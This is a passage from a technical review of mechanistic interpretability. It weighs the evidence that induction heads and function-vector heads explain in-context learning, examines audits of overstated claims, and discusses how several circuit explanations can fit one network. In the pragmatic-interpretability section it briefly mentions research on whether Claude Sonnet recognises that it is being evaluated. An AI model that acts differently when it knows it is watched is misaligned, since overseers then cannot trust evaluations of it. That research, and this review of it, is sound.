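The overall grade of "medium" for the broad claim about large models is based only on the timing argument, so the paper calls its evidence for large models correlational. The grades have some weaknesses, but they make it easy to see that the strongest experiments concern the smallest models.

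**Timing.** Models with more than one layer improved abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Their score rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the models became better at predicting repeated text. They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", as one would expect from heads that copy what followed "Mrs" before. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no such improvement.

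Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning could still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues note that the models may have learned at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would have made several mechanisms possible. They also note that they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, and they consider the argument stronger for the moment of the change than for the end of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) gives a reason for this caution. In the language model OLMoE, the two heads most selective for the induction pattern when it formed scored 165 and 156 times the baseline, but by the end of training these scores fell to 3 times and 1 times the baseline.

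**Architecture.** To intervene on the timing, Olsson and colleagues made induction possible with a single layer. They mixed the key at each position with the key before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. B's key can then contain information about A without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than a coincidence in time, but the change would also help any other mechanism that has to find a token by the one before it. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are a minimal mechanism for the improvement, and that larger models may use others as well.

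In ablations of small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score appeared to come from induction heads. Each ablation set one head's output to zero but kept every head's attention pattern as it was in an ordinary run. This method can't show that the previous-token head is necessary for induction, because the induction head's attention is frozen and it still attends to the token it copies after the previous-token head is removed. The results therefore concern what induction heads copy, not the whole two-head circuit.

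Ablating most other heads raised the score. Suppose an ablation increases the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 at token 50 and from 2.6 to 2.8 at token 500. The model is worse at both positions, but its score rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Olsson and colleagues suggest that context can help with more tokens once the model has lost other ways of predicting them.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not ablate heads in its large models because of the compute required. It also cautions that disrupted neurons and redundant heads can make ablations misleading in models with MLP blocks.

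**Abstract matching.** The fourth argument is that some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model meet the behavioural definition but do more than copy. During translation, one head attends to the word to be translated next. Another works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one, compared with roughly 25% if it attended evenly to all four types. These heads may be doing a looser version of induction, in which the earlier tokens only need to resemble A and B. Olsson and colleagues show where the heads attend and which logits they promote, but they don't show whether the model needs these heads for the tasks.

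The last two arguments extend the account to larger models. The mechanism in the weights could work on abstract features as well as exact tokens, and the training curves look similar at all sizes. However, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model also have about the same score, which casts doubt on the measure. The scores are close because the large model gains most of its advantage in the first ten tokens of the text, so a score that starts at token 50 leaves out much of what makes large models better at using context.

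### Heads that carry the task

Copying alone can't explain some few-shot tasks. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short" and then gives "big", the answer "small" isn't in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found heads that seem to carry information about which task to perform. For each head, they averaged its output over prompts with correct examples, then patched that average into prompts with shuffled answers. A head scores highly if the patch makes the right answer more probable.

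In GPT-J, they selected the 10 highest-scoring heads out of 448 and added up their average outputs for a task. They call the sum a function vector, and Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call the heads function-vector heads. Adding the vector to the activations at the end of a new prompt often made the model perform the task. These are average accuracies on six tasks, including antonyms and English-to-French translation:

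| | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences, raising GPT-J's rate of producing antonyms from 0.3% to 67.7% in one template.

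This is good evidence that the vector can trigger a task, but like other steering results, it doesn't show that the model needs these heads when it has proper examples. It also doesn't explain how the model finds an antonym. Todd and colleagues found that the vector worked much less well in late layers, which suggests that later components find the antonym. The heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but not all of them behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

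### Two ablation studies that seem to disagree

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly. They ranked the heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by how strongly they showed the induction attention pattern, and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

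In one task, the model had to label four-letter strings "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters and "Bar" otherwise. In another, it had to distinguish fruit–animal pairs from furniture–profession pairs. These are the accuracies after ten examples, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model and task | Full model | 3% induction heads ablated | Induction attention blocked in those heads | 3% random heads ablated |
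|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama, words | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2, letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, words | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

Ablating only 1% of the heads reduced Llama's accuracy on the letter task to 59.7%. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy compared with none. On the task of judging whether a sentence is subjective, ablating 1% of the heads removed 63.8% of Llama's improvement, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Few-shot accuracy usually fell more than accuracy without examples, so the ablation did more than lower general performance.

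To block induction attention, they stopped the heads from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. They take the resulting drop in performance as evidence that the heads depend on induction. But at the final colon, where the model predicts the label, this rule blocks every earlier label, right or wrong, so it would also disrupt function-vector heads, which attend to the answers in the examples. In InternLM2, blocking reduced performance more than ablating the heads did. This may be because a blocked head has to attend to other tokens and may copy misleading information from them, whereas an ablated head only outputs an average.

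Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the scores are related, since function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores can therefore also remove function-vector heads, which encode the task.

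They first ablated 1% to 20% of the heads by each score, on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, in agreement with Crosbie and Shutova. They then repeated the ablation but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, the effects were similar.

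This is strong evidence against the view that few-shot accuracy is mostly due to induction heads, at least on these tasks. The evidence for function-vector heads is weaker than it looks, because the two scores select heads in different ways. The function-vector score measures how much a head raises the probability of the right answer in a few-shot prompt, while the induction score is based on the head's attention on random tokens. We would therefore expect function-vector heads to matter more to few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by using different tasks to select and test the heads, but the selection still favours heads that affect few-shot answers.

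Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to the choice of measure, the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, and the size of the models. The format of the tasks may matter too. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the prompt contains the possible labels, so a head can help by copying one. Many of the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt took from Todd and colleagues require a word that isn't in the prompt. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks while sparing function-vector heads would help separate the effect of the task from that of the overlap.

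### How the measure changes the answer

Yin and Steinhardt ran the same ablations with the falling-loss score, which they call the token-loss difference to distinguish it from few-shot learning. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. That result fits poorly with the "strong" grade that Olsson and colleagues gave their ablations of small models. However, the two studies used different ablations, and Yin and Steinhardt left intact the heads that scored highly on both measures.

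The measures differ partly because they detect learning at different points in the context. In a compact format, ten pairs of short words may take up only about 50 tokens, so a model could learn a task from the whole prompt before the point where the falling-loss score begins. A model does well on that score by using hundreds of tokens of ordinary text, in which names and phrases often recur. Induction heads are well suited to predicting these repetitions, even if they contribute little to finding an antonym.

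The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning is fairly well supported for the fall in loss across the context in small attention-only models, but poorly supported for few-shot accuracy in larger ones. More ablations that measure the fall in loss would not settle whether induction heads explain few-shot accuracy. A researcher who wants to explain an ability has to show that her measure captures it, in addition to showing that a circuit affects the measure.

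The timing of few-shot learning complicates the claim that induction heads explain in-context learning. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads and continued to improve afterwards. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, but none changed in the other direction. Induction may therefore help models learn the function-vector mechanism, though Yin and Steinhardt note that the heads could instead be serving several functions at once. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. *Beyond Induction Heads*, by Minegishi and colleagues, also describes several phases, each with its own circuit, when a model has to infer the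 task from examples.

### Tracing a graph

Induction may still explain some abilities that look more sophisticated. Park and colleagues (2025) gave language models random walks on a graph, where each token stands for a point and the next token is always one of its neighbours. The models learned to make valid steps, and their representations of the tokens came to resemble the layout of the graph. These results suggested that the models first built a map of the graph and then used it to choose a step.

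Arditi (2026) proposes a simpler account in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. If B followed A earlier in the walk, A and B are neighbours, so predicting B the next time A appears always gives a valid step. Ablating the heads in the induction circuits substantially reduced performance. The argument shows that a model doesn't need a map to do the task, and the ablation supports the claim that these models rely on induction. The stronger claim that induction "fully" explains their performance also requires evidence that nothing else contributes.

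Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that models also infer the graph's structure. They mixed walks from two graphs and found that the activations could represent both layouts at once, in separate subspaces. Patching in late-layer activations from another run almost fully transferred that run's preference for one graph. These two results are weak evidence against induction, since a model may not use the layouts it represents, and late layers may already contain an answer that induction heads copied. Steering is more informative, because adding a vector for the difference between the graphs moved predictions in the intended direction, while control vectors of the same size or with shuffled labels did not.

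A better test would use valid steps that the model has not yet seen. Suppose the walk has gone from A to B but never from B to A. Simple induction gives no reason to predict A after B, but a model that has learned that A and B are neighbours should treat that step as valid. If the model raises the probability of A after B, and still does so when the researcher ablates the induction heads, it must be using something besides simple induction.

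## Audits of published claims and the number of explanations that fit

The claims that induction heads explain in-context learning and that models store facts in the layers where edits succeed both went further than their evidence. Cases like these can't show how common the problem is, because researchers recheck famous results far more often than ordinary ones. In 2026 two teams audited samples of papers, one for wording stronger than the method allows and the other for unstated assumptions. Both audits have serious limits. Neither addresses the possibility that several explanations pass the same tests, a problem that careful wording would not solve.

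### Wording stronger than the method

Joshi and colleagues, who sort claims by Pearl's causal ladder, ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. For each claim, they compared the rung that the method can reach with the rung that the wording implies:

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung}).$$

If a paper reports a linear probe (first rung) and concludes that layer 6 "encodes" tense (third rung), the gap is 2.

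Of the 185 scorable claims, 76 had a gap of 1 and 23 had a gap of 2. So 53.5% used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method allows (95% interval about 44% to 63%). The average rate was 0.64 for papers on circuit discovery and 0.35 for papers on practical applications. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the wording. For 12 claims, the gap came only from a conventional verb or from "the" in "the circuit". Counting those as acceptable lowers the rate to 47.0%.

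The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Seven language models, including Opus, then classified all the claims using the same codebook. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the claim's rung, which is below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims classified as overstated ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model, and was 41.9% when Opus used a fixed prompt. The interval of 44% to 63% reflects only which papers were in the sample, so it understates how much the result depends on the annotator.

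The coding rules also raise the count. They count "may encode" as "encodes" and always place verbs such as "represents" on the top rung. Yet the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers places "X encodes Y" on the lowest rung, as a claim about association. By that standard, the conclusion about tense has no gap. The codebook also flags the word "necessary" even in well-specified ablation studies. Some of the 99 flagged claims may therefore be fine, but the pilot doesn't show how many.

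Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable. In one worked example, an unnamed paper claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. They code its language as one or two rungs too strong, even though several groups had replicated the findings. The pilot does show that readers can't tell what kind of evidence a paper has from the verb it uses.

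### Missing assumptions

Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions that their causal claims depend on. For example, many studies of sparse autoencoders assume that a network has one true set of features for the autoencoder to find. In 2025, Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers could have worked out more easily which of their conclusions the finding cast doubt on.

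Lin and Liu chose 10 papers from four areas of the field, and one person coded them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three did so in part. Ten papers are too few to estimate how many papers in the field have a section on identification assumptions. Even if the sample had been random, finding none would be compatible with a rate of up to about 26%.

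Some of Lin and Liu's coding seems harsh. They record no test that could have refuted the indirect-object circuit. But they want researchers to test the assumption that a circuit includes every causal pathway, and the indirect-object paper tested roughly that with its completeness criterion. It reported that the circuit failed.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no section on identification assumptions, but the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, area, venue and year. An abstract can't show whether the full paper has such a section, so the result would probably have been 0 out of 30 even if every paper had one. A further check of 20 papers also used only abstracts. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not recode the full texts, but still summarise the result as "0/30 papers contain a dedicated identification-assumptions section". The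 claim may well be true, since the field has no convention of writing such sections, but only the audit of the first 10 papers supports it.

### Several circuits in one network

A paper can use the right method, word its claim carefully and state its assumptions, and another explanation may still fit equally well. Researchers call this non-identifiability. A proof in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a network small enough to show how it happens. The network has three hidden units,

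$$v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad v_3 = x,$$

and its output is $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, which always equals $x$.

Suppose a researcher tests inputs between 0 and 1 and sets every unit outside her circuit to zero. The circuit containing only $v_1$ and the circuit containing only $v_3$ both output $x$, as the whole network does, so both are perfectly faithful. She may find neither if she starts from the whole network and removes one unit at a time. Removing $v_1$ or $v_3$ makes the output 0, and removing $v_2$ makes it $2x$. Every unit therefore looks necessary, and the search stops with all three. The proof uses this example to show that some greedy searches can miss a minimal circuit.

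Testing a negative input would rule out $v_1$. At $x = -1$, $v_1$ outputs 0, but the network and $v_3$ both output −1. So whether the circuit is identifiable depends on the inputs tested as well as the network.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, counts the possible explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork separately and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

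One neuron can fit several gates because its activation may take more than two values, and the researcher has to decide which ones count as "true". A hypothetical network for XOR has $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = 2 - x_1 - x_2$ and output $y = 1 - \tfrac12|h_1 - h_2|$:

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two accounts of the network fit every row, and they differ in which values count as true. In the first, 1 and 2 both count as true, so $h_1$ means "at least one input is 1", $h_2$ means "not both are 1", and the network outputs 1 when both statements hold. In the second, only 2 counts as true, so $h_1$ means "both inputs are 1", $h_2$ means "neither is 1", and the network outputs 1 when neither statement holds.

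An interchange intervention can rule out both accounts. Suppose we run the network on a base with one input of 0 and one of 1, but copy in $h_1$ from a source where both inputs are 1. Under the first account, "at least one input is 1" is still true, so the output should stay at 1. Under the second, "both inputs are 1" becomes true, so the output should be 0. The network outputs 0.5, which matches neither prediction.

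In the real XOR network, though, more than one explanation still fit when tested with interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This result doesn't depend on the unrestricted nonlinear maps that can align any algorithm with a network, because the search considered only groups of neurons and which activations count as 0 or 1.

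As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts from algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

The counts overstate how many distinct explanations there are, because adding a connection that makes no difference to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. The networks also had much more capacity than one logic gate requires. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. But near-duplicate circuits can't account for the finding that two different algorithms fit one network perfectly.

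### Larger models and repeated training

Researchers can look for alternatives to a particular circuit in a language model, even though they cannot list every circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of non-identifiability in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In language models from three families, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) takes groups of neurons that a typical study might report and tests every subset of each group. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The paper also found that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

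*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis in ways researchers could reasonably defend and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This is more of a problem than finding different circuits that do the same thing, because choosing a circuit also means choosing between different accounts of the model.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examines whether a circuit found in one network also explains others trained on the same task, using 50 networks that model the fruit fly's visual system. Anatomical data determine which of 64 cell types connect to which, and training on a motion task sets the remaining parameters. All 50 networks therefore have the same wiring, and the researcher can silence cell types by name.

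After the motion-sensitive T4 and T5 cells were silenced, 40 of the networks reproduced their usual output on at most two of eight video clips, while two networks still reproduced it on at least six. Dhawan also searched for a small set of cell types that preserves the direction tuning of T4 and T5. The search started from 21 basic types, added up to 15 more, and succeeded in 25 networks. One type, Mi1, was in all 25 sets, but much of the rest varied.

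The 25 failures don't prove that those networks have no such set, since a greedy search can miss one. The tuning criterion also sets no limits on how strongly a cell responds, and when Dhawan added limits for six of the successful sets, only two still passed. Silencing T4 and T5 removes 8 of the 34 cell types that feed the network's output directly, so the damage may not come from losing the circuit. Even so, the results are a good reason not to generalise from one trained network to all others with the same design.

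### What a finite experiment can certify

Méloux and colleagues ask how many explanations fit. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask which claims an experiment can establish, and how many trials it needs. Their answer depends on the information distance $D^*$. This is the amount of evidence that each trial provides, on average, against the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. Otherwise, an experiment with error probability at most $\alpha$ that is sure to confirm a true claim needs on average at least

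$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials.

Experiments that measure only behaviour can leave $D^*$ at zero. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities after a fixed delay, so experiments that only set the input and read that output can never distinguish them. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

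For circuits, they consider claims such as "some set of at most three heads is sufficient". A set passes if copying its activations from another run makes the model prefer that run's answer on more than a share $\tau$ of prompts. If the best set succeeds at rate $\mu$, then

$$D^* = \mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 0.90$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a set that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least about 180 trials. A set that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200, because the number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the success rate $\mu$ and $\tau$.

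Researchers usually estimate the success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. He et al. found that this method is risky when several sets compete. It accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts.

They then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they registered the claim, the candidate sets of heads and the range of trials they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and for 89% of these the number of trials fell within the registered range. Showing that some set is sufficient took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient can take far more, because the researcher has to rule out each one. Ruling out all pairs of heads in one model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

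These methods can settle some questions about uniqueness. In five versions of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seed, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient for the indirect-object task at a threshold of 0.90. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads. So a smallest circuit can be unique within one network and still differ between networks that do the task almost equally well.

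But a certificate covers only the claim as the researcher defined it. Three heads are far fewer than the 26 in the circuit described earlier because He and colleagues copy activations only at the last token. Earlier heads have already affected those activations in the other run, so the certificate covers which heads carry the answer at that point, but not which heads compute it. It also doesn't show what algorithm those heads follow, and it applies only to prompts like the ones in the audit.

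### Is prediction and control enough?

One reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation. Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should choose a measurable task related to their real goal, try the simplest methods first, and judge their work by its results on that task. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being evaluated, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

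This approach makes many alternative explanations harmless. Someone who wants to predict the three-unit network on inputs between 0 and 1 can use either $v_1$ or $v_3$, regardless of which one produces the output. A steering vector can be useful even if infinitely many others would work as well. Researchers who take this approach should claim only that they can predict or control the model under the conditions they tested.

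Joshi and colleagues object that success on the chosen task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the real goal. They are right about inputs unlike those tested. For example, testing $v_1$ only between 0 and 1 would not reveal that it fails at −1. They add that probes on sparse-autoencoder features have failed when the data changed. They think identifiability theory can show which assumption to check and what failure to expect if that assumption is false.

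The theory's guarantees hold only if its assumptions are true of the real model and data, so testing is still necessary. A pragmatic researcher can also test negative inputs without any theory of identifiability. The disagreement matters most when she can't test the cases she cares about, such as when a model might behave differently once people rely on it. She then needs a reason to believe that the same mechanism will still operate, and past successful predictions are only part of that reason.

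### Disclosure, registration and stability

Other proposals keep the goal of explaining the mechanism but change how researchers report or test their claims. Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list their assumptions in a numbered section. They want authors to test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or describe a finding that would count against it. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues also includes the alternatives the experiment did not rule out, the choices the researchers varied, and the models and tasks the claim applies to.

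Disclosure would help readers notice that a circuit is sufficient only under mean ablation, or that nobody tried another random seed. It would not reduce the number of explanations that fit, and authors can list only the assumptions and alternatives they have thought of. The first account of modular addition could hardly have listed the pizza algorithm, which nobody had described yet. Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure sections could turn into boilerplate.

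This is a good argument for letting researchers add to the record after publication. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a public platform for replications, negative results and comments too small for a paper. It also proposes a system that tracks which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that if someone later refuted an assumption, readers could find the claims that relied on it.

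Registering predictions in advance addresses a different problem, the freedom to choose a threshold, metric or hypothesis after seeing the results. When Bugaud registered 15 candidate hypotheses about a mechanism in small recurrent networks, 13 missed their thresholds. The successful prediction distinguished networks with and without the property very well in 300 new networks (a score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5). Dhawan recorded a prediction that at least 35 of the 50 fly networks would respond to a certain still pattern as real flies do, and that the response would reverse when the pattern was reversed. Only three networks responded as predicted to each version of the pattern, and none did to both. Without the written prediction, this result would have been easy to leave out, though no outside party had timestamped the prediction.

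Registering a prediction can't distinguish between two explanations that both make it. The clock and pizza explanations both predict correct answers to modular addition, so registering that prediction would add nothing to the case for either. The researcher has to find a prediction on which they differ, which requires knowing the alternatives.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead tries to make circuit discovery more stable. It runs a discovery method on many random subsamples of the data and keeps only the components whose inclusion provably wouldn't change if someone edited a limited number of examples. On image classifiers, these circuits were up to 91% more accurate than ordinary ones while using 45% fewer neurons. The paper also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds for each of 100 image classes. The average overlap between circuits for the same class was 0.973, where 1 means identical.

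This would fix claims that depend on an accidental choice of examples or seed, but it would not correct a bias in the discovery method or show what the components do. On the three-unit network, a method that always returned $v_1$ for inputs between 0 and 1 would be perfectly stable, but its circuit would give the wrong output for every negative input.
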